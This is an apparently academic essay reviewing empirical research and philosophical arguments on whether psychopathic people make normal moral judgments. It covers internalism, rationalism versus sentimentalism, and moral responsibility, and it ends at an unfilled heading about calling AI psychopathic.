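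Research on psychopathic traits suggests that high scorers are rather like Ben. According to the summary in *When the killing has been done*, people with stronger psychopathic tendencies care less about moral norms, especially norms of fairness and avoiding harm. They also seem less sensitive to the consequences of their decisions and less reluctant to act. The evidence on reluctance to act is probably the least reliable. In a study that tested American online workers twice, a month apart, the estimates of sensitivity to consequences (C) and to norms (N) were fairly stable (correlations of 0.81 and 0.84), but the estimates of reluctance to act (I) were much less so (0.41).

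In 2020, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths reviewed research that used Hare's checklist and found no consistent deficit in moral judgment. The CNI results seem to contradict this, but they come largely from students and members of the public who filled in questionnaires, whereas the review covered people whom trained raters had assessed. Null results on ordinary dilemmas could also hide differences in how people reach their answers, as the example of Ann and Ben shows. The review is still a good reason to reject the claim that experiments have established a general deficit, but it is a weaker reason to think that psychopathic people weigh moral considerations as others do.

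A low value of N doesn't show ignorance either. It means that someone's answers change little when the norm changes, perhaps because he doesn't know the norm or perhaps because he gives it little weight. The question in the example above, "Would you give the student the medication?", is about what he would do, not what is right. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites Luke, Neumann and Gawronski alongside Cima and colleagues for the idea that psychopathic people can distinguish right from wrong but lack the motivation to act accordingly. If so, we should expect them to have a low N even though they know the rules.

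### Reasons and values

Tests based on Kohlberg's stages of moral thinking measure the reasoning behind people's choices. In one story from the best-known questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Participants rank the considerations that they think matter most to his decision. They score high for choosing general principles, whether or not they think he should steal. One high scorer may argue that a life is worth more than a law, and another that theft would undermine laws everyone depends on.

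People with more psychopathic traits put less weight on principles of this kind (correlation −0.22 across five samples) and slightly more on personal interest (0.11 across two). They scored no differently from other people on other Kohlbergian tests. Individual studies conflict. Campbell and colleagues found the expected pattern among 472 members of the public, while Link and colleagues reported in 1977 that psychopathic people reasoned at a higher level than others.

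Intelligence may explain some of the differences. These tests require people to compare abstract arguments, and in a study by O'Kane and colleagues, differences in IQ fully accounted for the lower scores of the more psychopathic men. Most people also never reach Kohlberg's highest stage, so if a low score meant that someone lacked moral knowledge, most people would lack it.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures people's values more directly, by asking how much various concerns matter to them when they decide whether something is wrong. Marshall and colleagues analysed it separately, in 4,294 people, because having different values isn't a deficit in reasoning. They borrow a comparison from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, that someone who prefers salty food to sweet doesn't have faulty taste buds.

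People with more psychopathic traits cared less about most of the concerns. The correlations were −0.26 for harm, −0.17 for fairness, −0.15 for purity, −0.14 for authority and −0.07 for loyalty, and all but the one for loyalty were significant. The correlation for harm was the largest, as we would expect if callousness is the core of psychopathy, but it was not significantly larger than the rest. Aharoni and colleagues found a narrower pattern in prisoners, confined to harm and fairness.

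The comparison with taste doesn't hold for concern about harm. On most moral theories, someone who thinks it matters little whether an act makes people suffer is mistaken, in a way that someone who dislikes sugar is not. But he may still be able to recognise that an act is wrong.

### Accidents, threats and punishment

Several researchers have looked for subtler differences, in cases where a person's answer depends on how much he takes a victim's experience into account.

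Young, Koenigs and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners judged accidental harm more permissible than other prisoners did. They suggest that most people judging an accident react to the victim's suffering as well as to the innocent intention, and that psychopathic people react less to the suffering. This explanation is attractive, but the psychopathic prisoners' answer is not clearly wrong, since many philosophers and most legal systems hold that we should judge people at least partly by what they meant to do. Feeling little for the victim could lead someone to the defensible verdict that an accident is nobody's fault.

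Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, came close to keeping the act the same and varying only the victim's suffering. In one of their stories, a stranger in a park points at you and laughs, and you throw a rock at him as hard as you can. The story has four versions:

- He sees the rock coming, flinches and cries out, and it knocks him unconscious.
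- He has his back turned, and it knocks him unconscious.
- He sees it coming and cries out, but you meant to miss and it goes just past him.
- He has his back turned, you meant to miss, and he never notices.

Thirty-nine young adults each judged eight stories, and Cardinale and Marsh then divided them into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised. Both halves judged throwing a rock that injured a man much worse than throwing one that missed him without his noticing. The low scorers also judged frightening him worse than missing him unnoticed, but the high scorers judged it hardly any worse. The high scorers rated his fear about as highly as the low scorers did, so they knew he was frightened but seem not to have thought that this made the act worse.

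This result would be important because it suggests a gap in moral judgment that ordinary tests can't detect. Everyone has learned that hurting people is wrong, so questions about injuries may be too easy. Few people have learned a specific rule about frightening someone without touching him, so they may have to rely on sympathy to judge whether that is wrong.

The evidence for the result is fragile, though. The difference between the two halves was significant in this experiment (p = 0.027) but narrowly missed significance in a repetition with 51 people (p = 0.052). Leniency about causing fear also didn't increase steadily with psychopathy scores. Cardinale and Marsh suggest that high and low scorers may reason differently, which could explain this. But people just above and just below the middle of a student sample have almost the same scores, so a theory that predicts a difference between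 the halves and no trend across the sample needs strong support.

Impulsive antisociality was the part of the questionnaire most closely related to leniency about fear. If a lack of sympathy explained this leniency, we might expect coldness to be more strongly related to it.

#### When the facets cancel out

Other studies of prisoners have also found that impulsive and antisocial traits, rather than callous ones, predict unusual moral judgments. Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 100 male offenders to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, and compared their answers with the usual ranking. Men with more lifestyle and antisocial traits matched it less closely, while men with more interpersonal and affective traits matched it more closely. These relationships cancelled out, so total PCL-R scores did not predict performance.

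In a later experiment, 245 prisoners in New Mexico and Wisconsin judged whether words or phrases described something wrong or not wrong while in a brain scanner. Some items were clearly bad, such as murder, lying and slavery. Others were good, such as charity and kindness, or controversial, such as gun control and animal testing. Men with higher total scores on the PCL-R called more of the bad items "not wrong". The lifestyle and antisocial traits accounted for this, and the interpersonal and affective traits were unrelated to it. Men with higher total scores also had less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, when they judged bad items compared with good ones.

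This is a real difference in verdicts, and the sample was much larger than in most dilemma research. The researchers had told the men that there were no right or wrong answers, so the men may have felt free to answer honestly. But the researchers scored the answers against earlier ratings by students, so a man who sincerely thinks that lying is not always wrong would count as mistaken when he only disagrees with the students.

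If moral knowledge depends on feeling, the affective facet of psychopathy should predict the worst performance. In both studies, callousness either made no difference or went with better performance. A sentimentalist could reply that the PCL-R is a crude measure of feeling, but the same measure made psychopathy look like evidence for sentimentalism.

The journalist Eric Dolan (2025), in *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it*, describes a study in which people with more psychopathic traits were less likely to punish unfair or norm-violating behaviour, especially when punishing it would cost them something. Self-interest explained this better than a failure to notice the unfairness. Most people will pay a little to punish a cheat who has wronged somebody else, so refusing may be a small example of knowing that something is wrong but not caring enough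 to act.

### Judging an act and choosing it

*When empathy leads to aggression*, published in 2025, still quotes Cima and colleagues' conclusion that psychopaths "know what is right or wrong, but simply don't care". If that is correct, psychopaths should give ordinary answers when asked whether an act is acceptable, but unusual answers when asked what they would do.

Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) tested this in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* by asking 102 French university students, 91 of them women, whether the action in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and you can divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep.

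Students with higher scores on Levenson's questionnaire were no more likely than others to call the sacrifices acceptable (p = 0.945), but they were slightly more likely to say that they would make them (p = 0.048). This second result came from the interpersonal and affective traits. For each ten extra points on that part of the questionnaire, the odds of saying they would sacrifice someone were about one and a half times as high. Ten points is a large difference, nearly two standard deviations in this group.

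The result for choice barely reached significance, and finding a significant relationship for choice but not for judgment doesn't by itself show that the two relationships differ in size. The estimates for total scores are far apart (0.19 for choice and 0.01 for judgment), so the contrast may be real. But the sample was a small group of students, few of whom are likely to have had extreme psychopathic traits.

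The result also doesn't show that high scorers do what they think is wrong. In half of the dilemmas, the victim was a relative, such as a cousin on a railway track. Students were about as likely to call the sacrifice acceptable when the victim was family, but their odds of choosing it fell by about two thirds. So ordinary people's choices don't match their judgments either. Some of them presumably think it acceptable to sacrifice a cousin but couldn't bring themselves to do it. A high scorer who would make a sacrifice he thinks acceptable is matching his choice to his judgment more closely than they are. To find people who would do what they think is wrong, researchers would have to count those who answer both "not acceptable" and "I would do it" about the same dilemma.

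Tassy and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because they worded the question differently. They state that Cima and colleagues asked whether it was moral to act and found no difference, while Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you…?" and found one. But Koenigs and colleagues write that they took the "Would you…?" format from earlier work that included Cima's study. If that is correct, both studies used the same format, so the wording can't explain the disagreement, and small samples are a simpler explanation.

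#### The same comparison in offenders

*Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) repeated the comparison with 60 male offenders in German prisons and psychiatric institutions. Their average PCL-R score was 23, and half reached the European threshold of 25. The men rated from 0 to 7 how acceptable each sacrifice was, and then how likely they would be to make it. All the dilemmas were personal ones.

Some dilemmas had no extra task. After others, the men saw faces showing emotion and either guessed the victim's sex, which didn't require thinking about the emotion, or said what emotion they had probably caused. Nicole Hauser and her colleagues, who ran the study, expected psychopathic men to take the victim's feelings into account more when they had to think about those feelings.

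In the plain condition, no facet of psychopathy predicted either judgment or choice. Across all conditions, men with higher interpersonal scores were more willing to sacrifice someone (p = 0.048), but they didn't rate the sacrifice as significantly more acceptable (p = 0.077). The two coefficients were almost the same (0.29 and 0.25), so there is little sign that the interpersonal traits affected choice more than judgment. These results therefore don't clearly confirm the French result.

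Even the relationship with choice depends on the statistical model. On their own, the interpersonal traits had correlations with choice of 0.02, 0.00 and 0.05 in the three conditions. Hauser and her colleagues found a relationship only after adjusting for the other facets, age and IQ. Interpersonal and affective scores were strongly correlated in this group (0.64), so the adjusted result describes men who are more charming and manipulative than we would expect from their callousness, and a sample of 60 can't have included many of them.

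The affective facet had a larger effect. Men who scored higher on callousness and lack of remorse were less willing to sacrifice someone and thought it less acceptable, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. They may have been trying to make a good impression, or they may have seen no reason to bother saving five strangers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither requires strong feelings for the victim.

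The men's answers to the two questions were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.89 between acceptability and choice in the plain condition. They answered one question immediately after the other, so many of them may have given the same number to be consistent. Such data could hardly show a gap between what people think is right and what they would do, even if one existed.

#### Self-control

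A more basic limit of "Would you…?" questions is that the answers are predictions. Someone who writes that he wouldn't push a stranger off a bridge has not had to stop himself from doing it. Callous people may act badly because they don't care enough about what they judge to be wrong, but people can also care and still fail to stop themselves.

A 2024 meta-analysis linked poor self-control in psychopathy to the antisocial and lifestyle facets, but not to the affective one. The link is partly true by definition, since those facets include items for impulsivity and poor behavioural controls. The lack of a link to the affective facet is more informative, because it suggests that feeling little guilt doesn't make someone bad at controlling himself. A fraudster who feels little guilt may still carry out a careful plan, and an impulsive man may sincerely say that violence is wrong and then hit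 somebody in a bar later that day.

The impulsive man and the fraudster act badly for different reasons, which the dilemmas can't distinguish. The prisoners in the Wisconsin study answered on paper, with as much time as they liked and nothing to gain from pushing anyone, so the test would involve neither the impulses that one man fails to control nor the money that the other takes.

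## Does psychopathy show that moral judgment needs emotion?

Philosophers have drawn two well-known, opposing arguments from psychopathy. One relies on the claim that psychopaths make genuine moral judgments but are not moved by them, and the other on the claim that their moral judgment is defective because their emotions are. Both arguments predate most of the experiments.

### Can someone judge an act wrong and not care?

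The argument against motivational internalism goes like this:

1. If internalism is true, anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motivation not to do it.
2. Psychopaths sincerely judge that acts such as assault are wrong.
3. Psychopaths have no motivation at all not to commit assault.
4. So internalism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an internalist must deny either that psychopaths sincerely judge assault wrong or that they are completely unmoved. Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, names the philosopher Adina Roskies among those who accept the argument. Roskies thinks motivation often accompanies moral judgment but is not part of it.

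The claim that psychopaths are completely unmoved by their moral judgments goes well beyond the evidence. A man who commits an assault may have had some motivation not to do it that was too weak to stop him, like someone who cheats on his expenses and feels slightly bad about it. Psychopathic people seem to feel less guilt and to react less to distress, but internalism only requires that moral judgments bring a little motivation, and no experiment has shown that psychopathic people have none.

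A better test would remove any incentive to do harm. Suppose a man can take £20 that costs nobody anything, or £20 from a stranger's pocket. If he doesn't care where the money comes from, he should choose at random. If he reliably takes the harmless money, he has some motivation to avoid harming the stranger, though it might be fear of trouble. Criminal records can't provide this evidence, because most crimes offer the offender something he wants.

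Some versions of internalism are even harder to refute. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith claims only that someone who judges an act wrong is either motivated not to do it or practically irrational. He wants to allow for people too depressed or exhausted to care about things they still believe matter. To refute Smith, a psychopath would have to sincerely judge an act wrong, feel no motivation to avoid it, and still be reasoning properly about what to do.

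#### "Wrong" in inverted commas

Internalists more often reply that psychopaths don't mean what they say. The idea comes from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (not the Hare of the checklist), who noted that people sometimes use words like "good" and "ought" as if in inverted commas, to report what others value. A teenager who calls an album "a classic" may only mean that critics call it one. Smith says the same about the amoralist's "wrong". He compares the amoralist to a person blind from birth who uses a machine to apply colour words correctly. Many would deny that this person has fully mastered those words. The comparison resembles Cleckley's colour-blind man.

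The analogy doesn't prove that the amoralist makes no judgments, though. The blind person with the machine can tell you that an apple is red, can be right or wrong about it, and can act on the information, but she doesn't know what red looks like. A psychopath might similarly know that assault is wrong without knowing what it is like to be appalled by it.

The inverted-commas reply can also be tested. Someone who uses "wrong" only to report other people's opinions has no reason to disagree with them. But in the study that showed words to 245 prisoners, men with higher psychopathy scores called more of the bad items "not wrong", and in questionnaire studies people with more psychopathic traits say that harm matters less to them. These seem to be their own opinions. If so, they have some moral views, and the reply can apply only to the verdicts they copy from others.

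Someone who merely reports other people's moral opinions should change his verdict when those opinions change. If an interviewer asked him to imagine that nearly everyone had come to approve of mugging tourists, he should say that mugging tourists would no longer be wrong. Blair asked psychopathic offenders a similar question, whether hitting would be wrong if a teacher permitted it, and they still said that it would be. Their answer is weak evidence because they may only have been trying to look reformed, but it doesn't support the internalist.

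Tovar-Bohórquez offers a more radical version of the reply. He calls most of what psychopaths say about morality "second-order" judgment, meaning that it reflects their awareness of local norms, and he thinks we should infer their real, "first-order" judgments mainly from how they typically behave. By this criterion, a great many ordinary people don't hold the moral views they state. Someone who says that factory farming is wrong but buys the cheapest chicken every week would really judge that it is fine. Perhaps some people like that are insincere, but most of us think people can do what they believe is wrong, and on this criterion nobody could do so habitually.

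#### A test of automatic reactions

Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators tested this by giving prisoners a priming task, in which a word such as "murder" should automatically push people towards a negative response if they have a negative attitude to it. The reaction takes under a second, so it is hard to fake. Prisoners low in psychopathy reacted this way to words for moral wrongs, while those high in psychopathy reacted much less or not at all, though they responded normally to unpleasant non-moral things. He concludes that psychopaths don't make moral judgments in the ordinary sense and that their moral talk is, in effect, in inverted commas.

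If he is right, psychopaths don't refute internalism, because those who lack the motivation also lack the judgment. This seems to conflict with his 2013 review with Schaich Borg, which found no evidence of severe deficits in psychopaths' moral cognition. Both can be true if "cognition" covers the verdicts people reach and the priming task measures something else that normally accompanies them.

But it is doubtful that an automatic reaction is part of judging. Sinnott-Armstrong borrowed the method from research on implicit bias, which finds that many people who believe in racial equality still have automatic negative reactions to some groups. We usually say that these people do believe in equality, even though their reactions don't match that belief. By the same reasoning, a prisoner who says that murder is wrong and has no automatic reaction to the word may believe what he says. The result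 is evidence that psychopathic people's moral verdicts lack the usual emotional backing, but internalists and their critics disagree about whether a verdict without it is a real moral judgment.

#### Half a moral judgment

In *Psychopathy and internalism*, Kumar tries to get around this dispute by asking what kind of mental state moral judgment is, much as a chemist asks what kind of stuff gold is. He argues that psychopaths make only "proto moral judgments" (quoted in Sackris), which have some features of moral judgment but lack others, so psychopaths are not clear counterexamples to internalism. He doesn't think this rescues internalism, which he argues can't explain why psychopaths have the moral deficits they do.

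The idea that someone can half-make a moral judgment is sensible, since children presumably pass through such a stage. But Kumar's evidence that psychopaths are in this position includes Blair's finding that they fail to separate moral from conventional wrongs. If they can separate them, as later studies suggest, they may meet Kumar's criterion more fully than he thought. They could then be counterexamples again, depending on whether they are completely unmoved.

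### Does bad moral judgment in good reasoners refute rationalism?

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopaths threaten moral rationalism, and Jesse Prinz has used them to support sentimentalism. With its steps separated, the argument is roughly this:

1. If moral judgment depended on reason and not on emotion, people who reason normally would make normal moral judgments.
2. Psychopaths reason normally.
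3. Psychopaths do not make normal moral judgments.
4. So moral judgment doesn't depend on reason alone.
5. Psychopaths' emotions are impaired, and this is the best explanation of their abnormal judgments.
6. So moral judgment depends on emotion.

Nichols and Prinz think moral judgment involves more than emotion. On Nichols's account, a psychopath has learned the rules but lacks the usual emotional response to what they forbid.

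The evidence that psychopaths make abnormal moral judgments is much weaker than it looked in 2002. They usually condemn the same serious wrongs as other people. On average, their answers to sacrificial dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning differ only slightly from other people's, and the most callous prisoners did not consistently do worst.

But a small deficit in moral judgment doesn't refute sentimentalism either, because the emotional deficits are fairly small too. In the trust game, the correlation between total psychopathy scores and expected guilt was −0.33. Suppose, for illustration, that guilt had a correlation of 0.5 with sound moral judgment, which would be very strong by the standards of psychology, and that psychopathy affected judgment in no other way. The correlation between psychopathy and sound judgment would then be −0.33 × 0.5, or about −0.17. That is close in size to the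 0.16 that Marshall and colleagues found for sacrificial dilemmas. So the available studies can hardly show whether emotion matters a lot to moral judgment or only a little.

#### Is psychopaths' reasoning really normal?

Rationalists have mostly disputed the claim that psychopaths reason normally. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, the ability to work out what to do and then do it, so rationalists can explain psychopaths' moral failings just as well as sentimentalists can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that rationalism is compatible with the evidence cited against it.

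Anecdotes suggest that some psychopaths have impaired reasoning as well as a lack of feeling. Robert Hare describes a man who found on his way to a party that he had forgotten his wallet, and who bludgeoned a shopkeeper to avoid paying for beer. Another man told interviewers that he planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of these jobs.

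The experimental evidence is less dramatic. Maibom lists several findings in a 2018 article in the collection that Jurjako and colleagues edited. Besides the narrow focus that Newman described, psychopathic people have trouble shifting attention from one feature of a situation to another. They learn normally from punishment in simple tasks but not when they are pursuing a goal. Once they have learned which choices are rewarded and which are punished, they are slow to adapt if this changes.

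Maibom thinks that such problems could produce immoral behaviour without any special moral defect. A robber who can think only about the till may overlook the shopkeeper's injuries, just as he overlooks the security camera. If this explanation is right, he would give the injuries their proper weight if reminded of them. The brain-imaging study by Meffert and colleagues offers mild support, since psychopathic offenders reacted more normally to other people's pain when told to empathise, although responding to a film on request is very different from refraining from violence.

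It is also unclear why poor attention should produce callousness in particular. Many people are impulsive, distractible and bad at planning, yet are very upset when they hurt somebody. Other people plan frauds carefully for years. If psychopaths' wrongdoing came mainly from bad reasoning, we would expect the good planners among them to be noticeably kinder, and there is no sign of that. Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, objects more generally that calling psychopaths irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. Many of them are not irrational in the ordinary sense, since they are good at getting what they want. If indifference to others is irrational by definition, then calling psychopaths irrational adds nothing to calling them indifferent.

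According to Maibom, Kennett's own explanation is that psychopaths don't understand what ends are or what reasons they generate. An end here is something a person is committed to over time, which gives her a reason to do dull or unpleasant things today. The would-be surgeon has only a daydream, because it doesn't give him a reason to study. If he doesn't understand how his own ends give him reasons, it is not surprising that other people's ends don't give him reasons either. Maibom finds this claim too sweeping, because psychopaths aren't generally impaired in making decisions. Their deficits in the laboratory are subtle, and someone can be bad at switching between tasks and still know what it is to have a reason.

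#### Are emotions part of reasoning?

*Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy* (Coates, 2017) discusses a version of the argument based on psychopaths' behaviour rather than their judgments. If psychopaths behave immorally because of emotional deficits and not faulty reasoning, moral norms may not be norms of reason at all. This version would still apply even if psychopaths' moral judgments were completely normal.

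Coates thinks rationalists should argue that emotions are involved in responding to rational norms, rather than insist that psychopaths reason badly. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed that bodily feelings steer people away from bad options before they have thought about them in detail. A woman who feels uneasy about a business partner and checks his accounts is responding to a reason through that feeling. If Coates is right, having weak emotions itself makes someone worse at responding to reasons, so psychopathy can't be a case in which emotion is impaired but reason is intact.

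Maibom argues that fear is central to good decisions but isn't the kind of emotion on which sentimentalists want to base morality. She expects that "a nimble sentimentalist" could still use fear to support sentimentalism, and suggests that both sentimentalism and rationalism need rebuilding.

A rationalist who adopts Coates's defence gives up the idea that someone without feelings could work out what is right and do it. Rationalists and sentimentalists would still disagree about what makes acts wrong. The rationalist says that kicking a dog is wrong because there is a decisive reason not to kick it, and that compassion helps us to notice the reason. A sentimentalist like Prinz says that its wrongness depends on our emotional attitudes towards such acts. Experiments on psychopathic people can't settle this disagreement, since both views predict that people with little compassion will kick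 more dogs.

#### The rational amoralist

In *Michael Smith, Rationalism, And The Moral Psychology Of Psychopathy*, Zarpentine separates two claims that a rationalist like Smith accepts. The conceptual claim is that calling an act morally required means saying that reason requires it. The substantive claim is that reason does require what we think of as moral behaviour. Rational amoralists threaten the substantive claim. If someone could reason faultlessly and see nothing in favour of helping a drowning child, reason wouldn't require people to help. A rationalist who kept the conceptual claim would then have to say that nobody has a moral duty to help the child. Zarpentine would rather reject rationalism than deny that duty.

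Showing that real psychopaths are rational amoralists is harder than the argument implies. Smith's rationalism concerns what people would want if they were fully rational, and no actual person is. A clever, indifferent swindler shows only that intelligence and indifference can go together. Smith can say that a fully rational version of the swindler would care about his victims. No study of actual people could prove him wrong, but for the same reason his theory gets no support from psychopaths who reason badly.

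#### The comparison with autism

Kennett's best-known argument, in "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), compares autistic people with psychopaths. Both are often said to lack empathy, but many autistic people are conscientious, dislike dishonesty and care a great deal about treating others fairly, while psychopaths don't care about fairness. She concludes that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral. She thinks that many autistic people arrive at morality without relying on empathy, by looking for rules and reasons that apply consistently to everyone, and that this concern to do what reason requires is the core of moral motivation. This Kantian idea would support rationalism.

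The comparison between autism and psychopathy is weak because "empathy" means different things in the two cases. Autistic people tend to have trouble with cognitive empathy, such as telling from someone's face or tone that she is upset, but many are distressed when they find out. Psychopathic people are roughly average at working out what others feel but seem to respond less to it. An autistic woman who doesn't notice that her friend is crying, but feels awful when somebody tells her, has the feeling that sentimentalists think is essential. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children separated moral from conventional wrongs, which fits his theory because it requires only that the children react to distress.

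The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that a strong attachment to order and consistency is itself emotional. Someone who is upset by an unfair rule and can't let it go is feeling as well as reasoning. Comparing autistic people with psychopaths therefore gives good evidence that people can be moral without being skilled at reading others, but poor evidence that they can be moral without any moral emotions. Autistic people also differ greatly from one another, so any generalization about what they feel will be false of many of them.

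### Are psychopaths to blame for what they do?

Suppose that psychopaths can tell right from wrong about as well as other people. Most of us would then blame them fully for hurting someone. Levy argues that we should still blame them less, because of what their acts mean to them:

1. How much blame someone deserves depends on the moral content of his act, which depends on what he intends and on which facts he is aware of and takes to be relevant.
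2. The worst harms to a person consist in wrecking her plans and cutting off her future, so intending such a harm requires understanding what it is to have a life of one's own.
3. Many psychopaths have only a poor understanding of this.
4. So their harmful acts have less moral content than similar acts by others, and they deserve less blame.

The evidence for the third step concerns "mental time travel", the ability to relive one's past and imagine oneself in the future. Levy takes the prisoner with four careers as a sign that psychopaths are stuck in the present. He also cites a questionnaire study in which people who felt trapped in the present scored higher on a scale of callousness and manipulation, although it didn't study psychopaths directly. Levy thinks a man who hardly has long-term plans himself won't grasp what it means to destroy someone else's. One murderer said his victim had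 "learned a hard lesson about life", and another offender felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug.

Those remarks could also come from contempt, or from men making excuses. And people who con others for a living have to understand plans rather well. A swindler who courts a widow for her savings talks about the house they will buy together because he knows that she wants a future and how she imagines it. Levy accepts that psychopaths who successfully pursue plans of their own may not have the deficit, so his argument covers mainly the impulsive and disorganised ones. He also acknowledges that he hasn't defended the principle in the first step.

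Levy's second argument concerns distress. A psychopath in a slave-owning society might break its rules by refusing to help catch a runaway. We wouldn't blame him, since the rule he broke had no moral force. Levy says that when the psychopath breaks a rule against assault, the situation looks the same to him, because he has again ignored a local rule that he has never seen as binding. But the cases differ in a way that he can appreciate, because the assault victim is screaming in front of him and he knows that he caused it.

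Philosophers like T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert would argue that rational agency is enough for blame. A rational agent who knows he is hurting someone, and treats that as no reason to stop, expresses the attitude that his victim's pain counts for nothing. The victim can reasonably resent that attitude even if the agent can't see what is wrong with it. Maibom has also argued that psychopaths' impairments don't excuse them. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes the opposing camp, which holds that someone must also be able to grasp moral reasons and control himself accordingly. The disagreement is about what blame requires, so better experiments on psychopaths won't end it.

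Some philosophers think that psychopaths are responsible in some ways but not others. David Shoemaker thinks that contempt for a psychopath's character is appropriate but anger at him is not. Finlay suggests that psychopaths might be morally but not criminally responsible. He thinks that we can fairly judge a man's character by what he does, even if he never had the power to be different, but that it is unjust to punish him for something he couldn't avoid. The argument against punishment depends on the doubtful claim that psychopaths inevitably commit crimes. Researchers found most of their subjects in prison, so they were likely to overlook psychopaths who never broke the law.

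The question matters for criminal law. In 2009 the defence in Brian Dugan's death-penalty case called the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl, who testified that emotion probably didn't inform Dugan's choices in the usual way. Sackris argues that courts should disregard such evidence for now, because psychopaths perform much like other people on tests of moral judgment and researchers haven't found a consistent defect in brain scans. Sinnott-Armstrong would find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity, since the legal test is often whether a defendant could appreciate that his act was wrong. He would then hold them in secure institutions that concentrate on treatment. His proposal depends on his interpretation of the priming results, which is weak support for changing the criminal law.

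### How philosophers have used the evidence

Jalava and Griffiths complained in 2017 that philosophers had relied heavily on Blair's work without good reason. His 1995 study supports their complaint. According to Sackris, Blair formed his psychopathic group of ten from the men's files, using only 16 of the checklist's 20 items. Their average adjusted score was 31.6, so some may have been below the usual threshold of 30. Only six failed to separate moral from conventional wrongs in the usual way. If the ten had been a random sample of psychopaths, six failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent.

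A very large literature on moral concepts, motivation and legal responsibility depends partly on how six men in English psychiatric hospitals talked about school rules. Sackris reports a related point from Jurjako and Malatesti, that doing badly on one task in one setting doesn't show that somebody lacks a capacity. A child who fails a spelling test in a noisy classroom may still be able to spell. To show that the capacity is missing, researchers would need to find failures on several different tasks that require it, and ideally a neural explanation.

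The critics sometimes overstate their case too. Sackris writes that every attempt to replicate Blair's finding has failed, but the boys in Dolan and Fullam's study did distinguish moral from conventional wrongs less clearly when a teacher allowed the act.

Sackris also argues, more ambitiously, that if people use the same general abilities to judge a murder and a meal, nobody could have defective moral judgment and normal judgment about everything else. Neuroscientists have not found a brain system that deals only with moral judgment, and he doubts that any emotion is specifically moral. He adds that general emotional dampening should affect everything. One patient with a severe brain injury barely spoke for a time, and later explained that she had nothing to say because nothing "mattered". Psychopaths, though, are often impulsive and promiscuous, which is not how people behave when nothing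 matters to them.

This is a good argument against the idea that psychopaths have no feelings, but it doesn't rule out a selective problem with morality. No part of the brain exists only for reading, yet people can have severe difficulty with reading and be good at most other things, because reading depends unusually heavily on certain general skills. Moral judgment could likewise depend unusually heavily on concern for other people, which matters much more in deciding whether it is all right to take a stranger's car than in choosing lunch.

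If the deficit in moral judgment is as small as the evidence suggests, Nichols's argument loses its main premise. The argument against internalism becomes slightly stronger, since it needs psychopaths to make proper moral judgments, but it still lacks evidence that they are completely unmoved by them. Coates's version, which starts from behaviour, and Levy's, which grants that psychopaths know the rules, depend on claims about why psychopaths behave badly and how well they understand other people's lives, not on a deficit in judgment. The evidence for those claims is no better.

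### Learning morality and using it

The claim that moral judgment needs emotion can mean several things, and psychopathy doesn't bear on all of them equally. One possible meaning is that people have to feel something whenever they make a moral judgment. That is not very plausible even for ordinary people, since a magistrate hearing her fifteenth shoplifting case of the morning may feel nothing about the theft and still judge that it is wrong. According to Tovar-Bohórquez's summary, Prinz therefore holds that moral judgments consist in emotional dispositions. On this view, the magistrate can judge without feeling anything at the time, because she would feel something if, for example, the thief had robbed her mother.

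Psychopathic people are a poor test of whether moral judgment needs a disposition to feel moral emotion, because they seem to have that disposition, though it is weaker than usual. Sentimentalists can say that it is strong enough for psychopathic people's verdicts to count as moral judgments but too weak to make them act on those judgments.

It could also mean that people need emotion as children to acquire the concept of a moral wrong, even if they could later manage without it. Blair's original theory was of this kind, since it holds that responses to others' distress, such as a sister's crying, shape moral development in childhood. An ideal test would compare people who lost their moral emotions as adults with people who never had them.

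Sackris mentions a man whose limbic system, a set of structures important to emotion, was completely destroyed without affecting his conception of morality. He was already an adult when the damage happened. Tovar-Bohórquez notes that people who injure the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults also tend to give acceptable answers to moral questions while behaving badly in real life. But in 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had injured the prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. They also behaved badly, but they reasoned about moral stories much as young children do, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment.

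We would expect this pattern if people need emotion to learn morality but need it much less to use what they have learned. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of patients, and an injury in infancy may disrupt many kinds of learning, so their difficulties may not come from missing emotions.

Psychopathic traits usually appear in childhood, so psychopathic people should resemble the two patients with early injuries, but on the whole they don't. They can generally say which acts are moral wrongs, and in one of Blair's own studies children with psychopathic tendencies also gave the usual reasons. Either weak emotions are enough to learn from, or there is another way to learn. Psychopathic people might learn by using their intelligence and hearing others explain, over many years, why they are angry.

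That second route raises a difficulty for rationalists. A colour-blind man can learn that ripe tomatoes are red from people who see red, but he couldn't have found it out in a village where everyone was colour-blind. Psychopathic people may depend on others in the same way. All of them grew up among people who minded being hit and said so. A society in which nobody minded might have plenty of rules but no idea of a moral wrong for a clever child to learn.

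## What do people mean when they call AI psychopathic?

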